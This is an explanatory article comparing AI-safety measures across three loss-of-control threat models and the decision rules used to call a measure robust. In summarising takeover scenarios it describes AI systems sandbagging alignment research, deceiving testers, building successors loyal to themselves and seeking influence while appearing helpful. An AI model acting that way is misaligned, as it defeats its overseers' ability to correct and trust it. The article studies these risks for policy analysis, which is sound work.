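# AI safety measures that hold up across different threat models: what they do and what they assume

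## Three accounts of how humans could lose control to AI

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with catastrophes, in which AI kills people on a vast scale or humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry that this could happen in two broad ways, if people turn very powerful AI into a weapon or if they lose control of it.

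Researchers who worry about losing control of AI disagree about how it would happen. A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which systems would do it, by what steps and how fast. Three threat models are common. In a fast takeover, one AI system, or many copies of it, gains decisive power within days to months of a jump in capability. In a gradual loss of control, humans lose influence over years as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. In a multipolar failure, many AI systems, companies or states compete, none dominates, and the competition displaces humans. A safety measure built for one threat model can be useless against another. A robust measure helps, or at least does no harm, under every threat model considered.

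### Basic terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network until it scores well on many tasks, but a network can score well without behaving as they intended. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, gives honesty as an example. If the training process does not distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest, it rewards both. Misalignment becomes dangerous when a system also plans ahead, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal. The evidence that real systems behave this way is suggestive but weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*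 (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". Most results pointed towards danger, but they came from artificial settings that may not resemble real use. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is a poor guide to systems in late 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes enormous computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *AI 2027* lists about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much. Only a few companies can afford this. Most of them keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can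 download and run.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. *AI 2027* measures it with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but leaves out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of current progress. A high multiplier brings diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would run out in 18 to 37 days.

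By December 2026 AI was already doing part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They did so without help, and the figure was up from 23% in March. Strong models were also spreading. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Automated research drives the fast-takeover account, and multipolar accounts begin with close competition between models. The gradual account begins with companies handing work to AI because it is quicker.

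### Fast takeover

In the conventional account, AI systems rapidly seize control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites several writers for this account, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book. Recursive self-improvement could carry a system from roughly human ability to far beyond it before institutions react. If that system is misaligned, it has reason to gain power, to prevent anyone from correcting it, and to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. On this view, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of safety. Barnett and Scher (2025) defend a version of the argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence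 soon, because developers barely understand how their systems work and have no reliable way to steer them.

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and by September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty. The company's monitors find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when random noise is added to them, which suggests the model had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also raise alarms, but these probes are prone to false positives. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 in October to keep using the model.

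In this "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 gains autonomy by giving excellent advice and lobbying well, so nobody sees a coup. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. AI kills humans with biological weapons only in mid-2030, after AI-run factories have made human labour unnecessary.

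AI 2027 presents its scenario as one possible future among many. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they considered a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible. The scenario depends most on how much automated research speeds up progress. Even there, the enormous workforce of AI researchers speeds it up only fiftyfold, because experiments need scarce compute.

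### Gradual loss of control

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that the catastrophe would resemble a sudden takeover. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. Machine learning is very good at finding whatever strategy improves the measured result. Christiano expects people to patch such failures for a while, until the systems grow too complex for human reasoning to correct. By then, companies and police forces would increasingly use manipulation to improve measured profit and measured security, and citizens would have only a vague sense that something had gone wrong.

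Christiano then describes a harsher possibility. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because acting helpfully is a good way to gain influence. These systems would behave well for as long as that helped them gain influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many could fail together, too fast for anyone to recover. Humans could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that the automated institution beneath them ignores it.

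*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system seeks influence. On its account, economies and states serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. By the figures it cites, around 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and wages let workers influence what companies produce through their spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If companies replaced their workers with AI to keep up with competitors, the government would live on taxes from AI profits, much as an oil state lives on oil, and would have less reason to please its citizens. It could share the new wealth among them, but they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Elections might continue throughout. If the process went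 far enough, people could lose access to land, energy and food even while the economy was growing.

Jedlička objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements, public rejection of the technology, or open conflict. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put the companies and countries that hold out at a disadvantage, and much of the disagreement is about whether enough of them could hold out together.

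### Multipolar failure

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) centres on that competition. In its "Production Web" story, technology companies sell software that automates management, and firms without it fall behind because they make deals more slowly. Automated companies in mining, construction and robotics begin to trade mostly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, with generous severance pay. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, so lawyers struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports, and the companies' business moves to countries that require less. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

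Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do or banks adapting instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out the steps. Fixing or closing one company would therefore let another take over its role.

Critch's story involves misalignment as well as competition, because its companies have opaque goals that nobody chose. If every company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders would presumably object before the oxygen ran out. The "flash war" in the same essay isolates the role of competition better. Two countries connect AI systems that detect attacks to automatic, all-out retaliation, each hoping to deter the other. One system malfunctions, and the policy of answering threats with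 threats makes the accident fatal.

### Four differences that decide which measures help

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Weeks to months | Years, perhaps with no clear moment of alarm | Years in the slow stories, almost none in a flash war |
| Actors who matter | A few leading developers and their governments | Nearly everyone who adopts AI | Competing companies and states |
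| An attack to repel | Yes, but possibly after humans have lost control | Not necessarily | None in the Production Web, a war in the fast version |
| Is aligning each system enough? | Largely | No | No |

Years of warning help only if people recognise the warning. Christiano thinks they may not, because most people will be getting richer, and because engineers who promptly fix small failures may prevent the medium-sized accident that would have alarmed everyone. The researchers in the *AI 2027* scenario are better placed in that they have specific evidence against a specific model and can take it to a committee that can switch the model off, but they lack time and proof.

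The accounts differ more in whether they involve an attack than in speed. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical. Security guards and virus screening have an attack to stop in the active case, but in the passive case everyone involved may be acting legally. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies that somebody is making a threat.

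Alignment would help most against a fast takeover, where one system's goals decide the outcome, but it would not determine whose goals the system serves. In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, researchers align a superintelligence, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up with power over everyone's future. The committee happens to use that power fairly well. In the gradual account, Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because obedient systems can still make their owners' employees and fellow citizens unnecessary.

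The sources don't fit these columns neatly. Critch describes both fast and slow multipolar scenarios, and Christiano's slow decline can end in a crash. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reworks the takeover story with three leading American companies a month apart, because the race looked that close at the start of 2026. A real crisis could start as one threat model describes and end as another does.

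### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a premise common in this literature, that people will fail to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Better AI methods transform an economy only after companies build products from them and workers and institutions then change their habits. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

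Narayanan and Kapoor also expect humans to keep control for commercial reasons. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They accept that models can deceive their testers, and treat this as an engineering problem to be addressed with auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They worry more about what people and organisations will do with AI in their own interests: mass surveillance, worse working conditions, greater inequality and the concentration of power. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large omission given scenarios like the flash war.

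AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by several of the *AI 2027* authors, expects recursive self-improvement to take hold within two to ten years and produce systems that would overwhelm such safeguards. It argues that slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not prevent this, because the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 support the point about AI companies, since they show a leading developer quickly handing its own research to AI. They do not show that the rest of the economy will move as fast, or that the people supervising those AI agents will lose control of them.

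The normal-technology view is the hardest test for any measure presented as good under every threat model. Someone who fears a fast takeover may want a few trusted bodies to tightly control the most powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would see that arrangement as adding to the concentration of power they already fear.

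## How a measure is shown to be robust

People who expect a fast takeover and people who expect AI to develop like electricity sometimes call the same measure "robust", but they may mean different things by it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has at least six rules that could define the word, and they often favour different measures. A claim of robustness therefore needs a rule, a list of scenarios and an estimate of what the measure would do in each.

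### Six rules and an invented example

Suppose a government can adopt one of three measures. A strict compute cap limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Disclosure rules require developers to publish what they build and how they test it. Spreading AI widely means encouraging open-weight releases and paying for public access, so that no company or state gets far ahead. The table uses invented numbers for each measure's net benefit (benefits minus costs, compared with doing nothing).

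| Net benefit (invented) | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compute cap | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Disclosure rules | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spreading AI widely | −6 | 3 | 5 |

A measure's net benefit could depend on the scenario. A cap could do a lot of good if the danger is one runaway system, but mostly hold back useful technology if it isn't. Wide access could keep a few owners from gaining too much power, but it would also put a dangerous system into more hands. In the formulas below, V(a, s) is the net benefit of measure a in scenario s.

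Dominance is the least controversial rule. Measure a dominates measure b if V(a, s) ≥ V(b, s) in every scenario s and V(a, s) > V(b, s) in at least one. Nobody has a reason to prefer a dominated measure, whatever they believe about the future. But dominance rarely settles a real argument, and it doesn't settle this one, because each measure does better than each of the others in at least one scenario.

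A no-regret measure has V(a, s) ≥ 0 in every scenario, so it never leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Only disclosure passes this test. A measure can pass without doing any good, since V(a, s) = 0 in every scenario is enough.

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", compares worst cases. It favours the measure with the largest value of

min over s of V(a, s).

The worst cases are −2 for the cap, 2 for disclosure and −6 for spreading AI. Maximin therefore also selects disclosure, although disclosure is not the best measure in any scenario.

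The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule based on regret, the gap between the best result available in a scenario and the result of the measure chosen:

R(a, s) = [max over b of V(b, s)] − V(a, s).

The best available results are 10 under fast takeover, 3 under gradual loss of control and 5 under multipolar failure. A measure's regret under each threat model is the best available result minus the measure's own result.

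| Regret (invented) | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compute cap | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Disclosure rules | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Spreading AI widely | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Minimax regret favours the cap, because its largest regret is the smallest of any measure's. A government that chose disclosure and then faced a fast takeover would have given up 8 points of benefit, more than it would give up with the cap in any scenario. Confusingly, disclosure is still a "no-regret" measure in the policy sense, because it never does net harm, even though it has a regret of 8 in Savage's sense.

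Expected value brings in probabilities. Each scenario gets a weight p(s), the weights add up to 1, and the best measure has the highest value of

Σ p(s) × V(a, s).

With equal weights, the cap scores 3, disclosure 2 and spreading AI about 0.7. With weights of 0.1 for fast takeover, 0.6 for gradual loss of control and 0.3 for multipolar failure, the cap scores 0.1, disclosure still scores 2 and spreading AI scores 2.7. Disclosure rarely comes first under this rule. If the two slower scenarios share the remaining weight equally, spreading AI leads when the weight on fast takeover is below 0.2, the cap leads when it is above about 0.24, and disclosure leads only between those values.

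The sixth rule counts the scenarios in which a measure does well enough. If "well enough" means a net benefit of at least 1, disclosure passes in all three scenarios and the other measures each pass in two. If it means at least 3, disclosure passes in none, and spreading AI ranks first because it passes in two. The ranking depends heavily on the threshold, which the rule doesn't specify.

The list of scenarios can matter more than the rule. Without the fast-takeover column, spreading AI dominates both alternatives, so all the rules lead to the same choice. Someone who considers a fast takeover impossible will think that choice is obvious.

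The choice under minimax regret also depends on which measures are compared, and adding one that the rule would never choose can change which of the others it picks. Suppose an adviser adds a reckless fourth measure with net benefits of −20, 9 and 0. Its largest regret is 30, so the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best available result under gradual loss of control from 3 to 9, which raises the cap's largest regret from 5 to 11. Disclosure's largest regret is still 8, so the rule now picks disclosure instead of the cap.

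Governments can also combine measures. If the benefits added up, the cap and disclosure together would yield 12, 0 and 3, which is never negative and beats the cap alone in every scenario. More generally, adding a measure that does some good in every scenario improves any plan, and none of the six rules gives a reason to leave it out. The rules conflict when measures exclude each other, as a strict cap and wide release largely do, or when they compete for the same money, staff and political attention. People with different fears can agree that disclosure rules are worth having and still disagree about whether to devote this year's legislative effort to them.

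### Robust Decision Making

A table of nine numbers is short enough to check by hand, but a realistic list of scenarios quickly grows too long. In work reviewed by the AI research group Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as who leads its development and how quickly capability grows. The features had 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios.

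In 2003 Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method now called Robust Decision Making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book written for the US policy research organisation RAND. They tested it on sustainable development over the 21st century. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision cannot agree on how the world works, how likely various futures are, or which results are good. It starts with proposed actions and uses computers to search for futures in which each would fail. In conventional analysis, the parties first agree on a prediction and then work out the best action.

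The method runs roughly as follows:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertain factors outside their control. Analysts build a computer model that links actions to results.
2. The analysts run the model many times. Each run combines one strategy with one plausible future, and a future counts as plausible unless available information refutes it.
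3. They calculate each strategy's regret in each future, and repeat the calculation for each set of values that the parties hold.
4. They search for futures in which a promising strategy has high regret, and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They revise the strategy to deal with its weaknesses, add any new futures that people have suggested, and search again.
6. The decision-makers choose among the strategies that are left, knowing in which futures and by whose values each one does badly.

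The book's formula for regret is Savage's with one addition, a subscript m for the set of values used to judge performance. For strategy j in future f,

Regretₘ(j, f) = [max over j′ of Performanceₘ(j′, f)] − Performanceₘ(j, f).

Analysts can also use relative regret, which divides this gap by the best performance available in that future. Falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures and values. The definition doesn't specify how small or how wide, so it belongs with the sixth rule, and the parties have to decide what is good enough.

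Lempert and colleagues did not adopt minimax regret as it stood because of several faults, listed in the RAND book, that Savage had already described. The rule often produces neither a best strategy nor a simple ranking. When a group uses it, a view counts equally whether one member holds it or nearly all do, and members can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures. The rule can also produce unreasonable results when a very unlikely future has enormous stakes. This is a serious fault for AI policy, because someone can nearly always describe a future in which omitting one more precaution kills everyone.

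The strategies that survive the search are often adaptive, meaning that they combine action now with signs to watch for and a plan for responding to them. In the invented example, the search would show that disclosure has high regret only under fast takeover. The government could then begin with disclosure and prepare a cap to impose if the published test results became alarming. This works only if the results come out early enough and the government acts on them. The book also warns that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices.

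Robust Decision Making searches many possible futures instead of predicting one, so it fails when the search leaves out the kind of future that actually arrives. The book therefore recommends including doubtful futures at first and removing them later if they prove impossible. The model used in the search need not predict anything, but it must represent the important ways in which actions could lead to results. Physical and economic laws help with this in environmental planning, but nobody has comparable laws for how a misaligned system would behave or how rival governments would respond to it.

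*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) applies the method to climate change and argues that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive there. The best-known claims of robustness in AI policy use the same idea, but they are based on sorting measures by argument, without simulated futures or an explicit table of results.

### How writers on AI use the idea

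Nick Bostrom ended the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by asking what people should do when the future of AI is so uncertain. According to *Superintelligence 29*, notes for an online reading group, his answer is that people should prefer projects with "robustly positive value", meaning projects that are good in many scenarios and on many moral views. Extra effort should also make a real difference to the projects, and they should be urgent, since some questions can wait for better-equipped successors.

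Two kinds of work met these tests. One was strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show that an apparently helpful intervention is harmful. The other was building capacity, such as a network of well-informed donors who could respond when such ideas appeared. Both prepare people to choose better later. In terms of the invented table, Bostrom wanted people to find out whether any plus signs should be minus signs before committing themselves. "Many scenarios" is a looser standard than "every scenario", so a project can be robustly positive in this sense without being a no-regret measure.

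One reader in the group objected that this advice looks like ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones even when the unknown odds are no worse on average. Decision theorists usually regard that preference as a mistake. The reader also suggested a defence that Bostrom had not offered. If people tend to overestimate the good their projects will do and underestimate the harm, a project that looks excellent under one set of assumptions is probably worse than it looks, and favouring robust projects corrects for the error. Robustness would then be a practical way to pursue expected value with biased estimates, but it would not justify choosing a measure that does less good after the bias has been corrected.

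In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use a stricter test. A policy should remain helpful, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Their general strategy is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret".

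| Group | Examples | "No regret"? |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy | Yes |
| Groundwork for technical defences and policy | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Yes |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, defences against identified risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
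| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | No |

The fourth group fails the test because its measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor see the reverse conflict in nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI through policies such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Besides concentrating power, nonproliferation could leave many products dependent on one model, so a single flaw would expose all of them. They think the two sides cannot settle this by compromise because each side's defence increases the danger the other fears.

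The classification is useful partly because it identifies some attractive policies as not robust. Its weakness is that it compares only two futures, one in which AI is a normal technology and one in which it becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence, and leaves out gradual loss of control. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI looks safe in both futures and may well be worth doing. But if humans lose influence because institutions keep handing work to AI, this policy could speed up that loss. Protecting the press and the labour market is more robust, since it would strengthen some of the institutions that gradual loss of control is expected to weaken.

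*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a more recent RAND report, considers uncertainty about timing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Some policies have value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods unlike today's. These include giving governments technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. The value of other policies depends on when AGI arrives. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs assumes that it is not.

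The report also examines a popular argument for preparing early, which is an informal version of minimax regret. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the losses could be severe. If it does so only in 2050, early preparation will have cost some money and left behind useful institutions. Sarma and colleagues reply that preparing too early does more harm than this suggests. Compliance costs favour big companies over start-ups, limits on current AI can weaken defences that depend on it, and nobody can count the inventions that cautious rules prevented. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any amount of precaution. They prefer actions that perform "reasonably well across multiple plausible futures", which is close to the definition in the 2003 book.

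A measure can be robust to when AGI arrives without being robust to how it could cause harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for American AI research and computing infrastructure regardless of timelines, because starting and stopping is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. But that support could bring the dangerous system sooner under a fast-takeover threat model, or intensify the race under a multipolar one. The recommendation may still be right, but the report's timeline test does not show that it is robust to the threats that concern people worried about losing control of AI.

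Even on timing, Sarma and colleagues concede a large exception. Some leaders of frontier AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and if they are right, many of the preparations may not mature in time. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin at once and put quick actions first. A slow programme to build government expertise would do little harm in this scenario, so it could still pass the no-regret test. But it would fail any demanding version of "good enough" there, in the scenario with the least time to correct mistakes.

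For the same reason, the report suggests signs that should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI automating more than half of AI research or completing software projects of several weeks on its own. The 46% that OpenAI reported for its agents is a narrower measure than the first sign, because it covers only short tasks that people chose to give them. The report warns against treating any such sign as an automatic trip wire. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other striking milestones, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

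The language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting of the report, as it discloses, and human researchers directed, checked and revised their work. This does not make the classification wrong, but it gives readers less reason to treat it as settled expert judgement and more reason to check the arguments themselves.

### Leaving out probabilities

Most of these approaches are meant to avoid putting a probability on catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument for avoiding it. They say a sound probability can come from a record of similar events, as when insurers price cover for car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe offers neither. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. On this view, multiplying such an estimate by the value of human survival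 still produces a guess, even though it looks like a calculation.

Forecasting results give the objection some support. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasts on the platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risks for months, and their estimates still did not converge. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, such as a disputed probability.

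Besides questioning the probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the consequences of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If so, every entry in a table of net benefits could have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. That undermines the no-regret test along with expected value, because showing that a measure is never harmful requires knowing the sign of its effect in each scenario.

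Defenders of probabilities also reply that leaving them out only hides them, because a scenario missing from the list has in effect been given a weight of zero. The 2003 RAND book accepts much of this. It calls the choice of any small number of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary", and says that people who choose a strategy have implicitly treated some futures as unimportant. It also cites psychological research suggesting that people are drawn more to stories that turn on a single dramatic event than to stories of slow accumulation. If that holds for AI, a group that picks its scenarios by discussion will tend to include a sudden takeover and may overlook a gradual one.

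Counting scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst splits gradual loss of control into two versions and multipolar failure into three, leaves fast takeover whole, and keeps the same invented benefits for each version. Weighting the six scenarios equally now gives fast takeover a weight of one sixth, and the measure with the highest expected value changes from the cap to spreading AI. The same thing can happen with thousands of simulated futures. A rule that favours whatever works in most of them counts each run equally, so the result depends on how many runs of each kind the analysts made. Splitting scenarios this way doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, but a single extreme scenario can determine the result under either rule.

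Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is an example of hidden weighting. They recommend cautiously pursuing the fourth group of policies for now, even though they say those policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. That is reasonable only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, or if governments could change course in time. They ask policymakers to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Convergence Analysis is more direct. It recommends testing strategies against several scenarios, and says that when none works in all of them, people will have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

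The 2003 book suggests asking how much the probabilities would have to change before the conclusion did, which avoids relying on their exact values. In the invented example, if the two slower scenarios share the remaining weight equally, the cap is best whenever the chance of a fast takeover exceeds about 24%. Two officials who put that chance at 40% and 80% should both choose the cap, despite their large disagreement. Two who put it at 1% and 10% should both choose to spread AI widely. Officials at 15% and 30% are closer together than the first pair, but they need to settle their disagreement before they can act.

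## What agreement among experts shows

Officials who cannot agree on probabilities may still want the same measure. This suggests a second way to argue that a measure is robust, which is to find people with opposed forecasts and see what they all endorse. Suppose one person expects a fast takeover, another expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, and both think a measure would do good. Each has then judged the measure's net benefit to be positive under their own forecast.

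Expert agreement that a measure would help covers only the futures those experts have in mind. It also shows only that the measure helps, not how much. Agreement is therefore better evidence that a measure is "no-regret" than that it should take priority over others.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people settle on an action without settling why it is right. Judges with different philosophies of law can reach the same verdict. In 1948 countries with very different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Such agreements suit problems that cannot wait for people to resolve the underlying dispute.

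Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is a good candidate for a measure that holds up across threat models. People who fear a fast takeover and people who fear mass surveillance can both support it without accepting each other's forecasts, because it would protect employees who reveal either a dangerous system that their company is hiding or mass surveillance.

Leaving out the reasons has drawbacks. If experts don't explain why they support a measure, nobody can tell when they will stop supporting it. An early bargain can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible development", which a company can accept without changing what it does.

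### Opponents who wrote together

The November 2025 Asterisk essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is the most direct attempt to find such agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI 2027, wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Four months earlier, Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise they found none. Carlini drafted the essay, and the others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

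They all supported the following policies:

- Invest in alignment research, and develop controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- Do not let current AI systems run critical systems by themselves, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
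- Build technical expertise in government.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, without pushing it into everything as fast as possible.
- Watch for companies that are rapidly improving their AI in secret.

Experts who agree often have different reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worry about secret progress because they expect automated research to cause an explosion in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow that growth, but they think secrecy would prevent proper oversight either way. Because both sides give their reasons, readers can check that each reason holds up without the other side's forecast.

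Their main practical disagreement is about control without alignment: restricting and monitoring an AI system so closely that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it were misaligned. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think such controls help with weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important. Both sides can support the same research today. But Narayanan and Kapoor might accept a company deploying a very powerful system under strict monitoring without knowing whether it was aligned, which the other three would have strong reasons to oppose.

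Experts could also later disagree about the rule on critical systems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once rigorous evidence shows that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

Nobody spoke for people who expect a gradual loss of control, which was also true of Narayanan and Kapoor's list of no-regret policies. This omission matters most for the policy of helping AI spread, because that could hasten the loss of control. The Asterisk essay supports the policy because AI products bring immediate benefits and defenders can learn to use AI against threats such as cyberattacks.

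All six writers of the essay also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined it as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely agreed, since their median dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The group expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently.

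If mathematics counts as science, that last expectation failed within months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The forecast about strong AGI could still prove right, since OpenAI's research agents are far from doing virtually everything. But their success rate doubled between March and October 2026, so the forecast looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The episode shows that opponents can check each other's reasoning carefully and still make the same mistake. Most of the shared policies, such as audits and government expertise, would become more urgent if strong AGI came early. The case for helping AI spread would weaken most, because it is strongest while AI remains a tool.

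### What surveys measure

Surveys reach more people than joint essays do, but the respondents usually don't have to answer one another's objections. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to take the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), and 51 replied. Of them, 25 worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. They rated 50 practices for AI companies from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

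| Most supported | Score | Least supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Do not deploy models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let rival companies' researchers examine models before deployment | 0.7 |
| Restrict how powerful models can be used | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
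| Hire outsiders to attack models and find weaknesses | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

Every practice had a positive average rating, and experts disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Most of the top five practices require a company to learn more about its own model. The bottom five require it to inform or admit outsiders, some of them competitors, or to hold back a product.

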